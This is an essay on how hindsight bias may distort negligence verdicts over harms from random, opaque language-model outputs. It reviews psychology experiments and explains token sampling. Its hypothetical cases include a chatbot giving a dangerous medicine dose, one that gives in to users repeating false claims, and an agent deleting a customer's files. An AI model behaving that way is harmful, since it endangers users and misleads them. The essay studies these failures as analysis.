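# Why random and opaque AI failures invite hindsight-biased negligence verdicts

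## Negligence, hindsight bias and how a model produces an output

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A court hearing a negligence claim already knows that the harm happened, and it must decide whether the defendant should have foreseen it. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome was and how easily others could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and lawyers have worried about it for decades in cases about surgeons, engineers and city councils. The language models behind chatbots and software agents generate text partly at random, through a calculation that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. Both properties may strengthen the bias in claims over harm from artificial intelligence.

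### What a claimant has to prove

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists four elements of negligence in American law: a duty of care owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. English law is similar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published a legal statement on AI harms (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of that statement, *AI liability*, lists duty, breach and causation, and adds that the loss must have been sufficiently foreseeable.

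Foreseeability is the question whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. Courts consider it at several points in a case. To decide duty, they ask whether the defendant should have had people like the claimant in mind. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a company that builds a general-purpose model will often avoid liability at this stage, because customers can put the model to so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable. To decide breach, courts ask which dangers a reasonable person would have guarded against, and under causation they ask whether the harm was too remote from the careless act. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes the practical role of foreseeability at each stage as limiting liability, since nobody can answer for every consequence of what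 they do.

Breach, which matters most here, is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, given what that person could have known at the time. American courts and textbooks often express it with the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of injury multiplied by its size (B < P × L).

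The best-known English warning against judging past conduct by later knowledge comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, kept the glass ampoules of the drug in phenol, a disinfectant, because germs on the outside of the glass could reach the needle. Phenol had seeped into the drug through cracks too fine to see. Graham had checked every ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that phenol could get through invisible ones, and neither did competent anaesthetists generally in 1947. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the danger in 1951.

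A deep dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak and saved the two men, and some other hospitals already used one. Lord Justice Somervell observed that the doctor would only have had to speak one sentence to a nurse. The Court of Appeal still found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." In Hand's terms, the burden was tiny and the injury enormous, but the probability must be the one a careful anaesthetist would have estimated in 1947, and such a person had no reason to think of the danger at all. Denning also accepted that somebody in the hospital must have been careless enough to jolt the ampoules, but this did not help the two men's case because whoever did it could not have foreseen what would follow.

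### Hindsight bias

Denning told judges to guard against being wise after the event, but the experimental evidence suggests that trying to do so does little to reduce hindsight bias.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the passage. Others also read a sentence reporting an outcome, which differed between groups, so most of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes based on the passage. The figures below come from the English-speaking students, about twenty to a group.

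| Outcome | Mean estimate without an ending | Mean estimate from those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all his events, Fischhoff told one group or another that each of 24 outcomes had happened. Every outcome seemed more likely once it was reported, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students told that the British had won gave much more weight to the detail that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students told that the Gurkhas had won.

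Some of this could be ordinary learning. Fischhoff conceded that nobody can say what the right probability was for a war that happened once, and that someone who had watched several such wars might reasonably revise an estimate after one more. Learning is a harder explanation to defend for his next two experiments. In one, he told participants to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still gave the reported outcomes probabilities 9.2 points higher than people who really did not know. In the other, he asked participants to guess the answers of fellow students who had not heard the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. This second task is the closest to that of a juror, who must work out what someone else could have foreseen.

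*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), which reviews a field that by then had more than 800 papers, distinguishes learning from bias by how people use the knowledge. A doctor who sees an unmistakable tumour on today's X-ray should use that knowledge to treat the patient, but it is an error to use it to fault a colleague who had only last year's X-ray.

Exact replications of the 1975 result have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a sizeable average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and their descriptions are so alike that they may be one study. One or two null results do not refute the effect, given how broad the literature is, but they are a reason not to apply Fischhoff's percentages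 to other settings.

Hindsight bias has at least three components, and Roese and Vohs give each a motto. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is misremembering one's own earlier estimate. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, that events could not have gone otherwise. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about what a person was able to predict. Roese and Vohs arrange these as levels, each building on the one below, but acknowledge that the evidence for this is sparse. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, treat them as separate phenomena. In their studies of political elections, memory distortion and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes ran in opposite directions.

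In court, memory distortion is a problem for witnesses, such as an engineer who testifies about how worried she was before a product launch, but not for jurors, who made no estimate before the accident. Inevitability and foreseeability can both affect jurors, and may lead to different verdicts. A juror can coherently believe that a disaster was bound to happen and that nobody could have known it, but only a belief that the defendant could have known supports a finding of breach.

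Kamin and Rachlinski tested the bias on a negligence claim. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour tape, with slides, about a drawbridge in the city of Duluth. In the foresight condition, the tape was of a planning hearing on whether the city should pay a bridge operator through the winter, when the river carried no traffic, in case ice or debris lodged under the bridge and caused a flood. In the hindsight condition, it was of a trial. The city had decided against the operator, a loose barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses on both tapes gave substantially the same evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years and had never risen as high as the bridge. The experimenters told both groups that the precaution was reasonable if the yearly chance of a preventable flood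 was above 10%, a rule they had derived from Hand's.

In foresight, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. In hindsight, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held that the city should have done so. Another 25 people heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways things might have turned out differently. Of this group, 14 (56%) still found the city liable.

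The study was small, and its jurors were students who decided alone. They heard nothing about the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski say may have widened the gap. Participants who decided against the city in hindsight put the flood risk at 17.8% on average, about the same as the 15.9% average among foresight participants who wanted the operator. Some people may therefore have settled on blame first and then picked a figure above the 10% line. The experiment also doesn't establish that the foresight group had the risk right, since people may underrate dangers that have not yet materialised. But the law is supposed to judge defendants by how things looked before the accident, and on these figures a choice that three quarters of people would have made beforehand looked negligent to most people afterwards.

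### How a language model draws its answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. To write an answer, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. An agent, meaning a model that can act on other software, works in the same way, except that some of the tokens form commands that another program carries out.

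A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. At 0.5 the favourite rises to 98% and the outsider falls to about 1 in 3,000. At 2 the favourite drops to 67% and the outsider comes up about once in 11 draws. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, only how much of the probability the unlikely ones get. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens before the draw, so that those cannot come up at all.

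Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one early random choice can affect the whole answer. A reply that opens with "Sure" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry". The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If an answer has 300 tokens and each had a 90% chance of being chosen, the chance of exactly that answer was 0.9<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Practically any long answer is this improbable word for word, including harmless ones, so the improbability of one exact wording is not evidence for or against negligence. The relevant measure of risk is the combined probability of all the answers that would do the same harm.

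A model's output distribution is the set of all responses it could give to one input, each with its probability. A transcript is the record of one conversation or one agent run, and it shows a single draw from the output distribution at each turn.

Anyone who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers, because the software makes a new random draw each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, since the software then always takes the top-scoring token, but the answers may still differ. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may then differ. Engineers can suppress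 this variation, but doing so usually slows the system. The prompt is also seldom the whole input. The model may have received hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier messages, stored notes about the user or fresh search results, and the company may since have replaced the model.

### In what sense the system is opaque

Companies keep many models secret, but a model is opaque even if its developer publishes everything about it. Training produces a list of numbers, called weights, which runs to billions in large models. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication that led to an answer, but they won't find a reason for the answer in any one weight or short list of weights. An engineer can take an ordinary machine apart, test its components and compare them with the drawings, whereas AI, as Selbst puts it, "is rarely decomposable".

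Selbst borrows an example from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. People sort junk email by topic, such as phishing scams or Viagra pitches. A trained filter sorts it by the frequency of certain words, which it has learned from millions of labelled messages. An engineer can print an accurate list of the words that determined how the filter classified a given email, but the list doesn't provide a rule that anyone could have applied or corrected. This difficulty is greater with language models, which are far larger than spam filters. Asking a model why it gave an answer doesn't resolve the difficulty, because the model generates its explanation by the same process as the answer.

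Selbst therefore expects injured patients to lose regularly, which runs against the worry about hindsight. If a doctor who relies on an AI tool cannot tell its errors from its successes, no amount of care on her part would have avoided a particular error, so the error counts as unforeseeable and the patient loses. The argument concerns people who use AI tools more than companies that build them, and it rests on legal doctrine, with no data on verdicts. It describes what should happen if courts apply the rule as written. Hindsight bias is a reason to doubt that they will, since the Duluth jurors were also given the rule. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Taskforce counts unpredictable outputs and opaque reasoning among the special difficulties of AI cases, and that it concludes these are no greater than the difficulties earlier technologies posed for the courts.

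Whether that calm is justified depends partly on four features of AI failures. A harmful output is a rare draw from a vast range of possible outputs. The court sees one vivid transcript, which does not show the failure rate, the share of relevant outputs that are harmful. Investigators who already know of the failure may find an explanation that makes its cause look obvious. And a tiny chance of harm on each query can make harm to someone nearly certain over millions of queries.

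## Experiments on chance, surprise and explanation in hindsight

When a language model causes harm, chance has usually played a part, the people involved are often surprised, and investigators may later find a cause. Psychologists have studied how each of these affects hindsight bias, mostly with stories about battles, laboratory results and traffic accidents. Their results on chance count against the idea that random failures attract more hindsight bias than ordinary ones.

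### Outcomes that chance decides

Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie (1991) repeated Fischhoff's experiment with two extra groups, who read the ending together with a sentence about its cause. One group read that the British won because of their troops' tight discipline, which an observer could have considered in advance. The other group read about a chance cause, a downpour that was "totally unexpected in the middle of the dry season".

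Participants who read about the discipline showed as much hindsight bias as those who learned only the outcome, while those who read about the downpour showed none.

The likely reason is that rain could have helped either army. A reader who knows that the British won can trace the victory to their discipline and then feel that discipline made victory likely all along, but can't do the same with a freak storm. In the other two groups, readers told only the ending showed as much bias as those also told a cause, presumably because the passage already held enough detail for them to find a cause themselves. On this evidence, attributing an outcome to chance lowers hindsight bias, but giving it a cause doesn't raise the bias above its usual level.

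A company that can show its chatbot's harmful reply was a one-in-a-million draw should benefit if the result carries over to AI, but there are two reasons not to assume that it does.

The experimenters told participants that the storm was unexpected, which comes close to telling them what to answer. In a lawsuit, the claimant would dispute that the failure was unexpected. The storm also had an external cause, whereas a company that runs a chatbot chose to generate its answers by random draw and knows that some draws will be bad. A juror could take "the failure was random" to mean that the company had bad luck, or as an admission that it knew such failures would happen.

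Someone who relies on a random process can also decide well and still get a bad result. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay on historical judgment, warns against judging a decision in isolation when decisions of that kind only "work out" on a percentage basis. In its example of welfare fraud, any fallible system for awarding benefits will pay some cheats and turn away some people who deserve help, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A critic who hears only about the cheats will think the system too lax. A chatbot that declines risky questions involves the same trade-off, because a stricter setting prevents some harmful answers but turns away more people with innocent questions. In a lawsuit over a harmful answer, the jury sees only one of these errors.

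### Finding a cause afterwards

Chance seems to weaken the bias because it leaves people without a cause for the outcome. In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008) based a theory of creeping determinism on this idea. Creeping determinism is Fischhoff's term for the growing sense that whatever happened had to happen. According to their causal model theory, a person who learns of an outcome first searches the story, or memory, for possible causes, then judges how well each one explains it. If one explains it easily, the outcome seems inevitable.

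Two experiments in Nestler and von Collani's *Hindsight Bias and the Activation of Counterfactual Mind-Sets* (2008) support the link between hindsight bias and causal explanation. Before reading a story and its ending, some participants unscrambled sentences about how things would have been different if something else had happened. They then rated the outcome as more inevitable than did people who did not do the exercise and people who never learned the ending. The increase was statistically associated with how strongly participants thought one particular earlier event had caused the outcome.

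This may help explain why the judge's warning had so little effect in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial. The judge asked jurors to think of ways events might have gone differently, and one such way is "if only the city had hired the operator", which also identifies a cause and someone to blame.

Fischhoff's passages contain many details that could serve as causes, so they can't show what happens when a story has none. Psychologists at Northeastern University therefore cut the stories down to single sentences. They gave 150 undergraduates, 25 in each of six groups, four stories: a battle, a gold-mining expedition, a court case and an epidemic. The battle story began with the fact that the Hutu and the Tutsi started fighting in 1952. A third of the students read nothing more about the background. Another third read an irrelevant sentence, that in 90% of earlier battles the Hutu had begun the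 day by travelling west. The rest read a relevant one, that in 90% of earlier battles the Hutu had shown superior discipline. Half of each third also learned that the Hutu won.

Everyone then estimated how likely that outcome was. The experimenters told students to answer as if they knew neither the ending nor the extra sentence. These are the averages over the four stories.

| Extra sentence | Estimate without the ending | Estimate with the ending | Gap |
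|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 53.7% | 0.5 points |
| Irrelevant | 48.4% | 55.2% | 6.8 points |
| Relevant | 60.3% | 68.8% | 8.5 points |

Only the last gap was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that knowing an outcome produces no hindsight bias unless people also have a relevant cause. The results don't support so strong a conclusion. The gap with the irrelevant sentence was 6.8 points, and with groups this small, the difference between 6.8 and 8.5 could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, the researchers again gave some students an ending and no extra sentence, and the gap was 7.6 points, just short of significance.

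Another comparison in the same table is closer to what happens in court. A juror in an AI case may know both the harm and the mechanism that investigators later identified, but has to judge someone who knew neither. Students who were given neither the ending nor an extra sentence put the probability of the outcome at 53.2%. Those who were given the ending and the relevant sentence, and told to disregard both, put it 15.6 points higher, at 68.8%. When the extra sentence was irrelevant, the difference was only 2 points. The relevant sentence without any ending raised the estimate to 60.3%, which is nearly half of the 15.6-point increase. People evidently find it hard to disregard a plausible mechanism as well as an outcome.

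The order of the facts may matter too. In work that Miceli, Kennedy and Sanna presented at a conference in 2010, hindsight bias was strongest when participants read about events in the order they happened, and weaker when the events were shuffled. A chat transcript always shows messages in order, with each seeming to lead to the next.

Roese and Vohs link the appeal of causal explanations to a 1993 argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People looking ahead recognize that many causes can lead to many outcomes. Once they know the outcome, they focus on it and tend to see a simple line from cause to effect, so they neglect randomness and overestimate how predictable the result was.

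A feature found in most failures may still have been of little use for predicting them. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and ten of them end in harm. Users had pasted in a long document in eight of those ten, and in 100,000 of the million overall. An investigator who starts from the failures finds a long document in 80% of them, which looks like a warning sign. An engineer who started from the long documents would have seen harm in 8 cases out of 100,000. The investigator can also search hundreds of features until one fits, while the engineer would have had to pick the right one beforehand.

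*For Those Condemned to Study the Past* gives an example from the stock market. Analysts who study price charts recognise one pattern as "resistance" to a rise and another as "support" for it. In the two charts the essay reproduces, the patterns are essentially identical until the prices diverge, so an analyst can explain either outcome, but only after seeing it.

### What surprise does

Researchers disagreed for years about how surprise affects hindsight bias. Some expected surprise to increase the bias because the gap between what people expected and what happened is larger. Others expected a real shock to leave people feeling that they would never have known, which should weaken the bias or even reverse it, so that people who know the outcome rate it as less likely than people who don't.

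Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, proposed a model in which surprise can either increase or reduce hindsight bias. An unexpected outcome prompts people to look for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the bias grows. If they don't, they stay surprised, and the bias shrinks or reverses. Expected outcomes produce little bias because people make little effort to explain them. Pezzo reports that four experiments support the model. Roese and Vohs, citing a dozen publications, also conclude that a surprising outcome can heighten the bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it.

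The Northeastern researchers also looked for a reversal. They gave another 100 students the same stories with the endings switched, so that the better-disciplined Hutu now lost. Students who had read the relevant sentence and knew the surprising ending put its probability at 39.3% on average, while those who had read the sentence but not the ending put it at 56.0%. That is a large reversal, but the second figure is strange, because these students thought the Hutu more likely to lose than win despite having just read that the Hutu were usually better disciplined. In the first experiment, students who had read the same sentence and no ending gave the Hutu about a 40% chance of losing, almost exactly what students who knew the ending gave in the second. The reversal may therefore be due more to an odd comparison group than to surprise.

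Mark and Mellor (1991) also found a reversal among workers who had lost their jobs. One explanation is self-protection, since it is more comfortable to believe that nobody could have seen a personal disaster coming. Pezzo's results suggest that people may need to feel responsible for the outcome before they protect themselves this way. An engineer who approved a product launch might therefore see a later accident as unforeseeable, while jurors, who had no part in it, see it as obvious.

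Nestler and Egloff (2009) concluded that surprise can increase or reverse hindsight bias, depending on which component of the bias researchers measure. An experiment that asks only whether an AI failure was bound to happen could therefore mislead researchers about whether jurors would think the developer could have known it would happen.

On Pezzo's account, a failure that nobody can explain should leave jurors puzzled and less likely to find the defendant negligent. A language model's opacity would therefore help the developer until an expert witness offered a cause. That cause would not have to be correct, because Pezzo's account requires only that people find the explanation convincing.

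An explanation from someone else may be especially convincing. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Maguire and colleagues (2011) about a person who overslept on the day of an important meeting. Some participants learned that a power cut had stopped the alarm clock, and others had to think of a reason themselves. The first group found the oversleeping less surprising. The paper also describes a study by Wong (1995), in which participants read either the real result or its opposite for each of 12 pieces of research on teaching, with or without an explanation. Explanations made the results seem more obvious.

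### From one result to the next

Jurors who see one harmful reply may also form a view of how often the model produces such replies. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied a similar inference with scientific experiments. Participants read how an experiment worked, then either saw its result or considered that result as a possibility. Those who saw the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to come out the same way. Having participants explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

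Part of this effect is sound reasoning. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn holding red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, an observer should then put the chance of blue somewhat above 50%.

How far above depends on what the observer believed at the start. If every mixture of balls seemed equally likely, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the chance that the next ball is blue as

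(*b* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *b* is the number of blue balls in *n* draws. That comes to 3/6, or 50%, before the fifth draw and 4/7, or 57%, after it.

Suppose the blue balls are harmful replies. An engineer who has seen 10,000 replies, all harmless, would put the chance of harm on the next one at 1 in 10,002. If that one is harmful, the estimate roughly doubles to 2 in 10,003, which is still only about 0.02%. Someone who has seen only the harmful reply would arrive at 2/3. The formula shows how much the estimate depends on the harmless replies, which a juror may never see. It doesn't predict what jurors will believe, because no juror really starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely. Even the engineer's doubled estimate is the wrong one for deciding breach, because nobody had it before the harm occurred.

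### Accidents on a screen

Computer animations of the kind lawyers show to juries can also strengthen hindsight bias. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) compared animations of traffic accidents with written descriptions and diagrams. According to a chart that Roese and Vohs later published in the *Harvard Business Review*, some participants saw normal traffic, some saw a driver make a mistake but not the accident that followed, and some saw the accident. The researchers asked how likely an accident had seemed. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations as with text and diagrams.

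The researchers also found an effect with animations that they did not find with text. People whose clip showed the driver's mistake and stopped shortly before the crash were more confident that an accident was coming than people who had seen the crash. Roese and colleagues named this the propensity effect and attributed it to people reading momentum and direction into moving objects. The effect disappeared when the clip stopped earlier. Animation can therefore make an accident look predictable even to someone who doesn't know how it ends, so hiding the outcome from a jury would not fully solve the problem.

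Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, argue that visual reconstructions make events clearer while hiding gaps and uncertainty in the underlying data. An accident investigator may know a car's speed only roughly, but an animator has to choose one speed. *The Psychologist* magazine quotes the 2006 team's warning that the result can be "a biased feeling of knowing".

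These results may not apply to chatbot conversations, which are text. They are more relevant to software agents, because a lawyer could replay an agent's run on a screen, click by click, up to the moment it deletes a customer's files. Jurors would see the sequence moving towards a visible end, but it is unclear whether this would affect them as a skidding car does, since the propensity effect may depend on physical motion.

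### A prediction and how to test it

These findings suggest that people should show less hindsight bias when a failure is described as a random draw than when the same failure is described with a mechanism. Wasserman and colleagues' downpour result supports the prediction about randomness, and the Northeastern figures give some support to the one about mechanisms. But none of these experiments involved an AI system, and the evidence on mechanisms is mixed even outside AI.

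Munnich and colleagues tested whether an explanation adds to hindsight bias in two experiments, one with 112 online workers and the other with 166 psychology students. Participants read about four real studies, including one on whether television delays toddlers' speech and another on whether people remember more with age. One group explained why a given result might occur without learning the real one. A second group learned the result and explained it themselves. A third received both the result and an explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite might have happened and rated how hard that was, how surprising the real result was, and how likely it was to recur if the study were repeated.

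The explanation had no reliable effect. Among the online workers, the groups differed significantly in surprise for only one of the four studies, and in the expected chance of a repeat result for none. Among the students, the groups differed only in the expected chance of a repeat, and only for one study. For that study, the group given the ready-made explanation averaged 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.19 for those who had learned the result and explained it themselves.

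This is weak evidence against the prediction. Participants in the first two groups also had to explain the result, so the experiment never compared an explained outcome with an unexplained one. Munnich and colleagues suspect that asking everyone to explain the opposite result eliminated the bias they were seeking. Research findings also differ from accidents in that nobody is to blame for them.

The size of the basic effect is uncertain too. In the failed 2025 replication, Seda and colleagues preregistered their plan and tested 431 people in Brazil, using the same Fischhoff experiment that Chen and colleagues had replicated successfully. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations, a fifth of the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues had found. If the bias varies this much between samples, a study might find no difference between two descriptions of an AI failure because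 its participants had no bias to reduce.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the description of the event. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85% when first asked to judge in hindsight. When the researchers then asked them to judge in foresight, their average fell to 49.22%, even though they still knew what had happened. Fischhoff's participants had not managed to correct their judgments in this way. An experiment on AI failures would have to ask every group exactly the same question, preferably one close to what a judge would ask a jury.

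A good test could use a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. Half the participants would read that the chatbot chooses its words partly at random and occasionally chooses badly. The other half would read that it tends to give in when a user repeats a false claim. Within each half, only some would learn that the patient was harmed. The others are needed for comparison because a mechanism may make harm look more likely even to people who don't know it occurred, as the relevant sentence did at Northeastern. The hindsight bias under each description is the difference between its two groups' judgments, which is expected to be smaller when the error is described as random.

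Comparing two gaps takes many more participants than measuring one. Suppose that the mechanism produces a bias of *d* standard deviations and the random draw produces none. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups needs about

*n* = 4 × (2.8 / *d*)²

people. If *d* is 0.4, that is 196 in each group, or nearly 800 in all. If *d* is 0.12, it is more than 2,000 in each group. The Northeastern experiments had 25.

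The researchers would also need to ask participants separately whether the harm was bound to happen, whether the developer could have foreseen it, and whether the developer was careless. A random-draw description might lower the first rating but not the others, since a participant can think that this patient was unlucky and that the developer should have expected some patient to be harmed. Both descriptions can also be true of the same failure. A chatbot may tend to give way to insistent users and still do so in only one conversation in a thousand, and in a trial each side would emphasize whichever of those facts helped its case.

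## Experiments on how people judge a machine from a single error

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, and the company's logs show that one reply in 100,000 contains an error like this. A juror could accept that figure and still show hindsight bias by overestimating how easily the developer could have predicted the error before launch. If she has seen only the one bad reply, she might overgeneralise from it and guess that one reply in a hundred is like it. Or she might believe the figure but decide as she would have without it. Psychologists call this denominator neglect because she gives too little weight to the 100,000.

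Researchers need a different comparison to detect each of these.

| Effect | What the juror gets wrong | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | How likely or foreseeable the failure was beforehand | People who know the outcome and people who don't |
| Overgeneralisation | How often this system, or others like it, fails | The rate people infer from one failure and the true rate |
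| Denominator neglect | How much a stated failure rate should matter | Verdicts of people who hear different rates |

A juror who overgeneralises from a single error can find breach without any hindsight bias. If a failure occurs in one reply in 100, a developer who tries 300 test prompts has a 95% chance of seeing it. If it occurs in one reply in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. A juror who wrongly believes the failure is common will therefore conclude, by good reasoning, that the developer either saw it or hardly tested.

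### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people infer about a language model from one answer. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects from law to arithmetic. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples.

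When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers didn't change people's estimates. People revised them mainly when the two questions seemed related, for example when a model that had failed a chemistry question next faced one on metabolism. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. Over 10,000 random pairs, its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures are predictions, though they mirror a pattern in the survey data, and they cover only whether people would revise their estimates, not by how much.

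An error on an easy question seems to lower people's opinion of a machine more than a correct answer raises it. If a model gets a basic question about colour wrong, people trust it less on hard chemistry, though a correct answer would have earned it little extra trust. An abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), reports laboratory experiments in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so inferred too much from AI failures on easy tasks. The abstract argues that this misleads people about AI, which can fail at things humans find easy and still perform well overall, though it would be a sensible way to judge a person. A chatbot that recommends a dose any pharmacist would recognise as lethal may therefore seem incompetent at everything.

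People also infer too much from successes. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, people saw a model correctly track which players had swapped positions in a soccer team and became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle. The model got that puzzle wrong. A developer who watches a few successful test runs before launch could make the same mistake.

### From one system to another

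A juror may also have read about another company's AI failure before the trial. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants to test whether people hold one algorithm's failure against another. In the first, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations. Two more studies used other stories and groups of people.

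| Participants | Subject of the story | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people representative of the US population | Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 people trained or working in technology | Unemployment fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |

The gap is about half a point each time, and it is no smaller among people who work with technology.

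Participants might have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers told 502 people that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, then described a failure by either an algorithm or a person. The gap remained, at 5.44 to 4.77. Because everyone heard the same rate, the study can't show whether a different rate would have changed their answers, so it doesn't establish denominator neglect.

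Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In the same study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 to 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. In a further study of 403 people, when the description added that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common, the rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Human oversight also lowered the rating. In a study of 304 people, it was 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone and 4.30 for one that only assisted a human.

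In several of these studies, the failing algorithm had got most of its calculations wrong, which is strong evidence of a defect, so they are less relevant to a single bad output. The studies described here show that people hold failures against algorithms more than against humans. But none had a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much learning of a failure made people think it had been likely.

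Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one system's failure to another also depends on how closely the systems are related. Arkansas and Kentucky may well have bought unrelated software, but two companies' chatbots may run on the same underlying model, in which case a failure in one is a good reason to worry about the other. Generalising from one conversation to another with the same model is easier still to justify, because the model's weights are the same in both, whereas an employee's error may be due to a bad day. But the software draws each answer at random, so one harmful reply proves only that the failure rate is above zero. Slovic and Fischhoff's participants made the same kind of inference when they thought an experiment more likely to repeat its result once they had seen it.

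### Judging machines by outcomes

People may also apply a different moral standard to machines. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared how people judge humans and AI systems in the same situation, using 80 scenarios and, according to a book review by Ho, more than 5,900 participants. Hidalgo wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that the main finding was that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

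In the statistical model behind that sentence, condemnation of a machine rises almost entirely with the harm it did. Condemnation of a person depends on harm multiplied by perceived intention, so a person who does great harm by accident is condemned only lightly, because perceived intention is close to zero. A machine that causes the same accident is condemned more. Negligence cases are mostly about accidents, so on this account juries see a machine's errors in the setting where people judge machines most harshly.

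Judging by outcomes differs from hindsight bias, because someone can condemn a machine for an accident that she agrees nobody could have predicted.

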